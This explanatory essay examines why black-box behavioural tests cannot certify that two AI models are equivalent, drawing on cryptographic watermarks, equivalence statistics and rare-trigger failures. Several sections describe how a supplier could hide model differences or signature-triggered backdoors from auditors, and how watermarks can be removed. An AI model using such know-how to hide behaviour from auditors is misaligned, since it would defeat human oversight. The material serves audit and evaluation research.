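# Why passing behavioural indistinguishability tests cannot certify that two models are equivalent

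## What counts as equivalent, and what a black-box test measures

A behavioural indistinguishability test compares two AI models by their answers alone. A tester sends prompts to both models and looks for differences in the replies by reading them, running a statistical test or training a classifier to guess which model wrote which reply. If the tester finds none, the models count as indistinguishable under that test. The method is appealing largely because it requires nothing from the developer beyond ordinary access to the models.

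The question of equivalence usually arises in an audit. An auditor has examined a language model at length and approved it (the reference model), and the developer later hands over another (the candidate model) and calls it the same for practical purposes. The candidate may be a fine-tuned version of the reference model, which has had some further training, or a quantized version, whose weights (the numbers that training sets) the developer has rounded to save memory. It may also be a smaller model trained on the reference model's outputs, a procedure called distillation, or whatever a cloud company runs under the reference model's name. The auditor has to decide whether the approval carries over, and that depends first on what "the same" means.

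### Five senses of "the same model"

For testing purposes, a language model is a conditional distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability M(y | x) to every possible reply y, building up that probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Asking the same question twice takes two draws from this distribution, so an unchanged model can give two different replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit of commercial model services as a statistical problem and gives the example of Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens to choose from and often writes replies of 250 tokens, so a single prompt has roughly 10^1,277 possible replies.

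Two models can then be the same in at least five senses:

- Equal weights: the two files hold the same numbers.
- Equal behaviour everywhere: both models assign the same probability to every reply, on every prompt.
- Equal behaviour on a prompt distribution: the probabilities agree on the prompts that turn up when a tester draws them from some stated distribution, such as last month's customer queries.
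- Equal safety decisions: both models refuse, comply or warn on the same requests, in whatever words.
- Equal response to further training: the same fine-tuning changes both in the same way.

Equal weights imply every other kind of equivalence on the list, provided that the same software runs both files with the same settings. Gao and colleagues point out that a company that starts from published weights can still give its users a different output distribution by quantizing the weights, adding a watermark to the output or getting a sampling setting wrong.

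Two models can behave identically on every input and still have different weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the ways in which different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest is to swap two hidden units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, one can also transform the "query" weights by one matrix and the "key" weights by a matching one so that the two changes cancel. Exact equality of behaviour does still constrain a model's internals, at least at the last layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves, under standard assumptions, that behaviourally equivalent models have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a shift.

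A black-box test gives less evidence about how the model will respond to training. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x computes the same function with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), since both products equal 1. But a small step of gradient descent, the standard training rule, changes the product by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the second network's product about fifty times as much. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a small transformer was embedded in a larger one that computed the same function. Training led to a flatter solution than the embedded one, with the same pretraining loss, but accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%.

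Equal behaviour on a prompt distribution is a weaker condition still, because two models that meet it can differ on any prompt to which the distribution gives zero probability. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts that no such string could begin with, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still produced equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so 43.7% of the time. They also trained two further models, one encouraged to balance the letters on such prompts and the other discouraged from doing so. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, so the test distribution could not distinguish them, but the two further models behaved very differently from each other on the prompts outside it.

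Equal behaviour everywhere implies equal safety decisions, but the converse is false, since two models can refuse the same requests in different words. Equal behaviour on a prompt distribution implies equal safety decisions only for requests in that distribution, and customer queries contain few serious attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether equal training produces equal safety decisions, using 150 models of a billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed between the three, and then gave every pretrained model the same safety training under two further seeds. They gave each of the final models 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in wording meant to get past a refusal), repeating each prompt 20 times.

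Chang and colleagues found that two copies of one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their per-prompt failure rates after correction for sampling noise. With a new pretraining seed and the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, only slightly above the 0.779 for models with different data. When the pretraining seed changed, the most effective attack template stayed the same in only 27% of model pairs. The models were small, with none above a billion parameters, but an auditor who knows only that a candidate had the same data and safety training as the reference should not assume that it fails on the same prompts.

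### The distinguishing game

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. A tester with white-box access can also read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing a reply. Comparing the two models' weight files immediately shows whether the weights are equal. If they differ, the tester still has to find out what effect the difference has, and most testers have only the outputs to work from.

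Cryptographers measure such comparisons with a game, and Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, adapts it to language models:

1. A referee secretly picks one of the two models by a fair coin toss. The result is the hidden bit.
2. The tester sends up to q prompts and reads the chosen model's replies. Each prompt may depend on the replies so far.
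3. The tester guesses which model was answering.

The tester's distinguishing advantage is |P(correct) − 1/2|, which ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1/2 for a tester that is always right. A tester that names the right model in 600 of 1,000 rounds has an estimated advantage of 0.10. The definition uses the absolute value because a tester that is reliably wrong could reverse its guesses.

Under Hasan's definition, a claim that two models are indistinguishable must specify the prompt distribution, the number of queries, the computing budget and the class of testers. The advantage of a class is the advantage of its best tester. Nobody can run every tester in the class, so Hasan reports the largest advantage among those tried. Apart from sampling error, this figure is a lower bound on the class's advantage, because an untried tester could do better.

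How well could the best conceivable tester do? The answer comes from total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out among its preliminaries, it also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. Suppose the reference refuses a certain request 10% of the time and the candidate 30%, and the tester sees only whether the model refused. The distance is 0.20. The best strategy is to guess "candidate" after a refusal and "reference" otherwise, which is right with probability ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.60. The advantage is 0.10, half the distance, and this holds in general for a single sample. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language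 Generation* (2019) proves the same relation for distributions over text. (Many papers define advantage as the difference between the probabilities that a tester outputs "1" on each model, which doubles the figure.)

More queries make the models easier to tell apart. After 100 repetitions of that request, the tester expects about 10 refusals from one model and 30 from the other, and a cut-off near 19 identifies the model correctly about 99% of the time. When prompts are drawn from a distribution, the distance between the two models' prompt-and-reply pairs is the average of their distances on single prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. This means a prompt that never occurs doesn't affect the distance, even if the models answer it very differently.

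### Unlimited testers and feasible ones

Total variation distance measures how well a tester with unlimited computing power can tell two distributions apart, but real testers have limited time. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no tester running in feasible time, which theorists take to mean polynomial time, gains more than a negligible advantage. This can be true even when the total variation distance between them is large.

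*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from prediction. Every individual's outcome is fixed in advance, half "yes" and half "no", but no efficient computation can tell which half anyone belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half is wrong about every person. The distance between its simulated outcomes and the real ones is 0.5, so a tester with unlimited computation could correctly identify a single case as real or simulated 75% of the time. A feasible tester does hardly better than chance. Designers can also deliberately create this gap between what unlimited and feasible testers can detect by using pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to any feasible tester who lacks the key.

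Dwork and colleagues build on this with outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no tester in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn from a predictor's probabilities. It has four levels of strength, depending on what the tester may see. Their example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. At the weakest level, the board sees only patient files with outcomes, real or simulated. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it may also query the program on patients of its own choosing, and at the fourth, it may read the code.

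The levels differ greatly in difficulty. For the two lower levels, there is always a predictor that passes and is not much larger than the testers it has to satisfy. Once the board can choose its own queries, there are cases where no predictor of comparable size passes, under plausible assumptions about the difficulty of a well-studied counting problem. Dwork and colleagues take this as scientific support for giving auditors query access, since records of past predictions allow only much weaker tests. They also stress that passing even the top level does not guarantee that a predictor is close to the truth. Their setting compares a predictor with nature and has yes-or-no outcomes, while *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the construction to generative models with richer outcomes. The same levels can describe how much an auditor was allowed to see when comparing a reference model with a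 candidate, but the theorems do not automatically apply to that comparison.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

An auditor has a finite number of replies and runs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do. Gao and colleagues formulate it as the reference and the candidate having the same joint distribution of prompts and replies when prompts are drawn from a stated distribution. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none. The auditor sets this rate beforehand, usually at 5%. Power is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is one of a given kind and size, so the auditor can't set it without specifying that difference.

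Suppose the reference wrongly complies with 10% of harmful requests and the candidate with 13%. With 100 requests to each model, a standard test at the 5% level detects this difference only about 10% of the time, so the candidate usually passes. With 3,000 requests to each, the test detects it about 95% of the time. Passing the smaller test is therefore almost no evidence against a difference of this size, and an auditor who wanted a pass could make one more likely by testing less.

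Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the same mistake as widespread across the life sciences, where papers report a non-significant result as "no difference". They recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first sets an equivalence margin, the size of difference too small to matter. The test then has to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the margin and that it lies below its negative. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls wholly inside the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is the standard introduction for psychologists. Drug regulators have long used this approach, and count a generic drug as bioequivalent if the interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If there is too little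 data, the interval is wide and the test fails to establish equivalence, as it should. A large sample can reveal a real difference that is still inside the margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out what this costs for quantized models and other compressed ones. Let d be the share of test items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m the margin on accuracy. For 80% power, and assuming that the true difference is zero, the number of items needed is

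n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √d / m)².

In the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public evaluation records, the median d was 0.12. At that value, certifying equivalence takes 1,855 items for a margin of two percentage points and 7,420 for a margin of one. Most of the published evaluations were too small. Among newer releases from one vendor, 17.2% of comparisons could be certified as equivalent within two points, 6.1% showed a detectable difference, and more than three quarters supported neither conclusion. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no margin declared in advance for any of them.

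The result of an equivalence test can depend on which quantity the declared margin applies to. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, yet in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. An equivalence test on average accuracy does not detect such changes. This may be acceptable for a benchmark score but often isn't for safety, because an attacker needs only one harmful response, and a two-percentage-point margin over 1,855 requests allows 37 on which only the candidate does harm.

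### Three gaps

Between "our tests found no difference" and "these are equivalent models" lie three separate inferences, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The first gap is between the tests someone ran and all the tests anyone could feasibly run. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to conformance testing in software, where a finite set of experiments shows only that a program meets its specification on the paths those experiments exercised. More and better-chosen prompts narrow the gap, but the number needed can be impractically large. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that an evaluation cannot accurately estimate a model's risk in use when the situations that matter rarely appear among the test prompts, even if each prompt is chosen based on earlier replies.

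A second gap separates passing every feasible test from behaving identically. It comes from the tester's limited computing power, so extra prompts do not close it. In a separate theorem, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses cryptographic functions to build safe and unsafe models that no tester with bounded computing power can tell apart without a secret key. The theorem concerns what a supplier could build, and ordinary training shows no sign of hiding differences so well. For Chang and colleagues' models, failure rates on 50 random jailbreak prompts were enough to identify, 98% of the time, which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. The second gap therefore matters much more when the auditor has reason to distrust the supplier.

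Finally, even checking every prompt would not show that two models are equivalent, because models with the same outputs can have different weights and can diverge under the same fine-tuning. If the auditor approved the reference model partly because of an inspection of its internals, or because of how it held up under further training, behavioural evidence alone is not enough to extend that part of the approval to the candidate.

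## A watermarked language model that no efficient test separates from the original

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into a model's replies to recognise them later. In their survey *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) list its uses as tracing misinformation, catching students who submit machine-written essays, and keeping machine-written text out of future training data. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable format. The provider usually adds the watermark while sampling the reply, so a watermarked candidate can have exactly the same weights as the reference model.

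Many watermarks change a model's outputs in ways that a patient tester can find. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that no feasible test can detect without the secret key, whatever the prompts. The watermarked model still differs from the original, and anyone with the key can demonstrate the difference. The construction relies on cryptographic pseudorandomness, which produces outputs that look random but are not.

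### Outputs that only look random

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same output. The usual example is multiplying two large primes, which a computer does almost instantly. Online encryption has long relied on the difficulty of recovering the primes from their product.

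A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no feasible tester can tell from a uniformly random one. Suppose a generator G turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings. G has at most 2^128 different outputs, one for each seed, so it can produce at most a 2^−128 fraction of the 2^256 possible strings.

In the distinguishing game, the tester now receives either an output of G or a uniformly random string. A tester with unlimited time can run G on every seed, list the results and answer "generator" exactly when the string is on the list. This tester always identifies outputs of G correctly, and it misidentifies a random string with probability at most 2^−128. Its advantage is within 2^−129 of the maximum of 1/2, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 1 − 2^−128.

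No feasible tester can make that list. A billion computers, each trying a billion seeds per second, would need about ten trillion years. Trying every seed is only the crudest attack, and a badly designed generator may have a pattern that gives it away immediately. When we call G pseudorandom, we claim that no feasible method does noticeably better than guessing. The formal definition covers a family of generators with ever longer seeds, and requires every polynomial-time tester's advantage to shrink faster than any inverse power of the seed length. It doesn't settle whether a specific generator is safe at 128 bits, which is a practical judgement.

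A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_s, one for each key s, that provides far more pseudorandom bits than a generator could write out. Anyone with the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. Without the key, no feasible tester can tell F_s from a truly random function, which assigns independent coin tosses to every input, even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) describes this as random access to an enormous pad of recorded coin flips. For inputs and outputs of 128 bits, the pad would hold 2^135 bits, and a 128-bit key replaces it.

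They built such functions from any generator that doubles the length of its input, as G does. To compute F_s(x), one runs G on the key and splits the 256-bit result into two halves. One keeps the left half if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1. One then runs G on that half, chooses again using the second bit of x, and repeats this for each remaining bit. The last half kept is F_s(x).

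Cryptographers later showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Pseudorandom functions therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do, a result that Bogdanov and Rosen call remarkable in *Pseudorandom Functions*. A one-way function only has to hide its input, while a pseudorandom function has to withstand every feasible test for non-random behaviour.

### The hybrid argument

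For the two models with different refusal rates, 100 queries turned an advantage of 0.10 into near certainty. Cryptographers use a proof technique called the hybrid argument to show that repeated queries cannot do the same with a tiny advantage against G.

Suppose a tester receives q strings, either all from G or all random. Between these two cases one can define a series of mixtures, in which the first i strings are random and the remaining q − i come from G. Let p_i be the probability that the tester answers "random" on mixture i. Then p_0 belongs to the case where every string comes from G, p_q to the case where every string is random, and

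p_q − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_q − p_(q−1)).

A tester's gap is the difference between two answer probabilities, which is twice its advantage. If the total gap is δ, at least one of the q steps must have a gap of δ/q or larger. Neighbouring mixtures differ in a single string, so the tester can also be used to test one string. Given a string of unknown origin, one puts it in position i, tosses coins for the strings before it, runs G on fresh seeds for the strings after it, and runs the tester on the whole set. If the best position is unknown, picking one at random still gives a gap of δ/q on average. So if no feasible tester has a gap larger than ε on one string, none has a gap larger than qε on q strings.

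Repetition helps a tester only if they have a noticeable advantage to begin with. With ε = 2^−80 and about a billion strings (2^30), the bound is 2^−50, or roughly one in a quadrillion. For the two models with different refusal rates, ε is 0.20, so the same bound reaches 1 after five queries and rules nothing out.

The argument needs one change for a pseudorandom function, because the function's tree of halves has far too many nodes to replace one by one. But q queries on k-bit inputs reach at most q nodes on each of the k levels. We can toss the coins for a node when a query first reaches it, so at most qk replacements are enough and the gap is at most qkε. The same bound holds when the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers, because we don't have to generate an answer until its query arrives.

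### Watermarks that shift the probabilities

The obvious way to watermark text is to make the model favour some tokens. The provider uses a secret rule to put half of all tokens on a preferred list, and the model chooses those somewhat more often. Anyone who knows the rule can then check whether a text has more preferred tokens than expected. Christ and colleagues trace the idea to steganography, the study of hidden messages, and describe the widely used watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues as essentially this method.

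A tester can find such a bias without knowing the rule, by repeating a prompt and counting the answers, as with the refusal rates. If the original model answers "heads" half the time when asked to toss a coin, and the watermark raises this to 60%, a tester who repeats the prompt 400 times can identify the model correctly about 98% of the time. The two-sample tests that Gao and colleagues apply to commercial services rely on the same kind of discrepancy.

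Some newer watermarks are "distortion-free", meaning that a single reply has exactly the distribution it would have without the watermark. Wang and Shang (2025) point out in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* that this covers only a single reply, and that many of these watermarks are detectable across several. One well-known scheme takes its randomness from a fixed cyclic list of secret numbers, so the number of different replies to a prompt grows only in proportion to the length of the list. If the list allows 256 replies, a tester who asks the same question 50 times has about a 99% chance of seeing a repeated reply, whereas the original model would almost never write the same long answer twice.

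### How the undetectable watermark works

Christ and colleagues first encode each token as a string of bits. GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough for each. The model's token probabilities determine the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.

One ordinary way to sample this bit is to draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and output 1 if u ≤ p, and 0 otherwise. This gives a 1 with probability exactly p. If the provider draws all the u's in advance and keeps them secret, a single reply has the same distribution as before from the user's point of view. But the provider now has a list of numbers that correlates with the text.

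To check a text against the list, the provider gives each bit a score of ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. The following table gives these scores for four bits of a watermarked reply and four bits that somebody wrote without the list.

| Model's p | Secret u | Watermarked bit | Score | Unrelated bit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.66 | 1 | 0.21 |
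| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 1 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 6.41 | | 2.86 |

A 1 scores highly when u is small, and the watermarked model outputs a 1 only when u is small enough. In unrelated text, the bits are independent of the u's, and the average score is 1 per bit. In watermarked text, the average is 1 + ln 2 · H(p), where H(p) is the bit's entropy, which measures its unpredictability from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a fair coin. A fair bit scores 1.69 on average, a bit with p = 0.9 scores 1.33, and a bit whose outcome was certain scores 1, the same as in unrelated text. Over 1,000 fair bits, watermarked text scores about 1,693 in total, while unrelated text scores about 1,000, give or take 32. The provider can compute the score without the prompt or the model's probabilities.

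This version works only once. If the provider reuses the same u's, anyone who sends the same prompt twice gets the same reply twice. Each reply needs its own numbers, and the provider has to be able to work out later, from the text alone, which numbers they were. Christ and colleagues' solution is to derive them from the beginning of the reply:

1. The provider samples the first bits with fresh randomness and adds up −log₂ of the probability of each bit chosen. They call this running total the empirical entropy of the text. It measures how many random bits went into producing it.
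2. Once the total reaches a security parameter λ, say 128, the text so far becomes a label r for this reply.
3. For every later bit i, the provider replaces u with F_s(r, i), the output of a pseudorandom function with secret key s, read as a number between 0 and 1.

The key-holder does not know where the label ends, so they try every possible ending. For each one, they recompute the u's and add up the scores of the remaining n bits. If any total exceeds n + λ√n, the text counts as watermarked. A prompt with only one sensible reply never produces enough entropy for a label, so the provider returns that reply without a watermark.

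### The theorem and its entropy condition

Christ and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every language model can be given an undetectable watermark. Their definition of "undetectable" closely resembles an audit. A polynomial-time tester can query both the original model and the unknown one with any prompts, and still has only a negligible advantage over guessing whether the unknown model is watermarked. The scheme is also sound, meaning that text written without the key has a negligible chance of being flagged as watermarked.

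The proof of undetectability first replaces F_s with a truly random function. A feasible tester that could detect the replacement could also tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by assumption. The second step shows that the watermarked replies then have exactly the original distribution unless two replies share a label, since every new label leads to fresh random numbers. A label has at least λ bits of empirical entropy, so any particular one appears with probability at most 2^−λ, and reply number t repeats an earlier label with probability at most (t − 1) · 2^−λ. For λ = 128 and a million replies, these probabilities add up to less than 10^−26.

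The entropy condition applies only to recognising the watermark. The key-holder will almost certainly recognise a reply of L bits if its empirical entropy is at least (4 / ln 2) · λ√L. The threshold includes √L because the watermark's signal has to exceed the noise in the score of unrelated text, which grows with √L. For λ = 128, the guarantee would begin only at about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 tokens, even if every bit of the reply were a fair coin toss. In practice, the detector would succeed after about 2,000 tokens of such random text, but ordinary prose is much more predictable and would need to be longer.

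Some such condition is unavoidable. Christ and colleagues show that if a scheme often marks replies with t bits of empirical entropy or less, a tester can detect it with a number of queries exponential in t. For t = 10, each of these replies has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so there are at most 1,024 of them and the tester can measure how often each one occurs. The provider can therefore hide the mark only in replies so improbable that an efficient tester is unlikely to see the same one twice.

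### What an unlimited tester would find

The two models differ greatly. Once the watermarked model has produced a label, the key and the prompt determine every later bit, so each label has exactly one continuation. The original model could continue in an enormous number of ways.

As in the counting example, suppose the key has 128 bits and a reply's continuation after the label has 256 bits of empirical entropy. A tester with unlimited computing power who can compute the original model's probabilities tries all 2^128 keys and checks whether any yields this exact continuation. If the reply is watermarked, the true key always does. The chance that the original model produces a continuation this improbable that some key also yields is at most 2^128 × 2^−256 = 2^−128, so this tester can identify the model from one long reply.

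Christ and colleagues prove that a tester with unlimited time can detect any sound watermark whose key-holder recognises at least a share ε of the replies to some prompt. The tester collects 10K/ε² replies from each model, where K is the key's length in bits, and runs the detector on both sets with every possible key. With some key, the detector will flag many of the watermarked replies and almost none of the original ones. For a 128-bit key and half of all replies recognised, this takes 5,120 replies from each model. An auditor could easily collect that many, but trying all 2^128 keys is infeasible.

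If the provider replaces the pseudorandom function with a long list of truly random numbers and uses each number only once, the watermarked replies have exactly the original distribution until the list runs out. Until then, even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot distinguish the two models. The list serves as the key, so the provider has to store a key as long as all the text it will ever mark.

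### Whether a difference that nobody can see matters

For many purposes, a difference that no feasible test can find does not matter in practice, and an auditor should treat the two models as equivalent. If the watermarked model gave noticeably more harmful replies than the original, as judged by any grader that runs in feasible time without the key, that grader could tell the models apart, which contradicts the theorem. The same reasoning covers accuracy, refusal rates, tone and anything else that an auditor could measure from the replies. Christ and colleagues use it to argue that their watermark cannot lower the quality of the text. An auditor who approved the original model on measurements of this kind can extend the approval to the watermarked one.

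The argument fails for anything that depends on the key. Whoever holds the key can easily tell the two models apart and trace text produced by the watermarked one. A whistleblower who drafts a statement with the watermarked model may therefore be identifiable, especially if the provider gives each customer a separate key, whereas the original model adds no watermark. An auditor asked whether the service protects its users' anonymity would give different answers for the two models, but without the key, no set of prompts would help the auditor determine which one the service runs.

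If the provider publishes the key or somebody leaks it, anyone can distinguish the models from then on, even though neither model has changed. A finding of "indistinguishable" therefore depends partly on what the tester knows at the time of the test. Access to the weights doesn't help, because the watermark is in the sampling software. An auditor would have to inspect that software or see the key.

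The key-holder can't always detect the watermark, because users can often remove it by paraphrasing or translating the text. Christ and colleagues prove that a user who can dictate how a reply begins can remove any undetectable watermark. The user requests one token at a time, giving the text so far as the start of the reply. Each token is then the first of a new reply, so it must have nearly the same distribution as in the original model for the watermark to be undetectable. They calculated that an 8,000-token text would cost about $960 this way at 2023 GPT-4 prices, instead of $0.48.

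Christ and colleagues give a construction and proofs for what a provider could build, but no measurements on a deployed system. Wang and Shang judged in 2025 that none of the undetectable schemes was practical yet. The theorem is important for audits mainly because a supplier can use cryptography to hide harmless marks and also behaviour that the key-holder switches on, for instance with a backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature.

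### The unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Bogdanov and Rosen explain the connection. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed key fits a set of answers from F_s, so finding a key that fits is a problem in NP. If P equalled NP, a feasible tester could solve it. Given enough answers, the tester would find a key whenever they came from F_s and almost never when they came from a random function, so it could tell the two apart. Neither pseudorandom functions nor one-way functions would then exist.

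The watermark theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to establish this, because it would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but confidence in such assumptions can change. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that the same two companies had disproved the exponential time hypothesis a month earlier. Researchers had widely used this hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. After the refutation, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97%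 to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the algebraic result (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). One-way functions remain possible, because a running time can be less than exponential and still far more than polynomial.

A more immediate concern is that the specific functions people use could be broken. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The watermark theorem would still hold if any one function were broken, as long as some one-way function exists. But a working watermark has to use a particular function, and may become detectable if somebody breaks it.

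Watermarks that survive more editing tend to need stronger assumptions. Mazor, Morgan and Pass note in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) that Christ and colleagues' scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, but it can detect the watermark only if large blocks of the text stay unchanged. Schemes that still work after many of the words have been replaced need further assumptions, such as that systems of equations are hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong.

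If these assumptions were false, feasible tests could detect the hidden differences. An auditor who keeps the replies from an earlier comparison can re-examine them if the key leaks or somebody breaks the function that uses it.

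## Two models that differ only on rare inputs

The watermark stays hidden only if one-way functions exist. Two models can also pass as identical without cryptography, if the prompts that reveal the difference are rare. Suppose a candidate model answers exactly as the reference does, except on questions about one uncommon drug, where a faulty batch of fine-tuning data has made its advice dangerous. One question about that drug could expose the fault, but a tester who doesn't know to ask about the drug can find the fault only by chance.

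### How many tests it takes

Let ε be the probability that a prompt from the test distribution is a trigger, meaning one on which the two models differ. To give the tester the best possible chance, assume that one reply to a trigger is enough to reveal the difference. A random prompt misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so m independent prompts all miss them with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

A tester who wants to find a trigger with probability at least 1 − η needs this to be no larger than η. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(1/η) / −ln(1 − ε). For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, so the number of prompts needed is

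m ≈ ln(1/η) / ε.

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, the tester needs about three million prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only about a 1% chance of finding the difference. The last column of the table shows how often users would meet the same triggers on a service that answers a billion prompts a day, if their prompts followed the test distribution.

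| Share of prompts that are triggers | Chance that 10,000 prompts include one | Prompts needed for 95% confidence | Triggers per day among a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 300 million | 10 |

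Such a service receives three million prompts about every four minutes. That is as many as the auditor's unaffordable test would require, but nobody compares the service's replies with the reference model's.

Real tests do worse than the table suggests, because a model may misbehave on only some of its replies to a trigger, or the grader may overlook some bad replies. If a reply to a trigger reveals the difference with probability c, then cε replaces ε in the formula. If c is one in ten, the tester needs thirty million prompts instead of three million. Repeating each prompt does not make up for this, because for a fixed number of replies, the tester is most likely to find a trigger by sending a new random prompt every time.

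### What zero differences allow

A tester who finds no differences in m independent trials can use the same formula to bound ε. Setting (1 − ε)^m equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives about 3/m, so the 95% confidence interval for ε runs from 0 to about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6/m.

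After 10,000 prompts without a difference, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the models differ on at most 0.03% of prompts. This establishes equivalence within that margin, but at a billion prompts a day, the models could still differ on 300,000 prompts daily.

The rule also requires independent trials. A test set of 100 questions, each in 100 paraphrases, contains 10,000 prompts, but if all paraphrases of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000. The bound also covers only the kinds of difference that the tester would have recognised, so checking only for harmful content gives no bound on rare factual errors.

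### Rare in testing, common in use

Test prompts often come from a different distribution than prompts in real use, contrary to the assumption so far. Let δ be the probability that a prompt in real use is a trigger. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. If snow is the trigger, δ may be close to 1 for an owner in a snowy region even though ε is tiny. The rule of three gives an upper bound on ε but not on δ.

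An auditor can extend the limit to δ only by knowing something about how the two distributions are related. If no prompt is more than r times as common in use as in testing, then δ is at most rε, and a clean test of m prompts gives a bound of 3r/m on δ. With r = 100, the auditor needs 100 times as many prompts for the same bound. If the auditor knows only that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most τ, then δ is at most ε + τ. If τ is 0.01, no amount of testing can bring the bound below 1%, because the 1% of use that testing misses might consist entirely of triggers.

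Srivastava calculates how badly such a mismatch can mislead a tester estimating a model's risk in use, defined as its average loss on a scale from 0 for a harmless reply to 1 for the worst. The tester has either a safe model or an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers, where its average loss differs by L. Their risks therefore differ by at least δL.

A passive tester draws m prompts at random from the test distribution. For any method of turning the replies into an estimate, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

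(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m.

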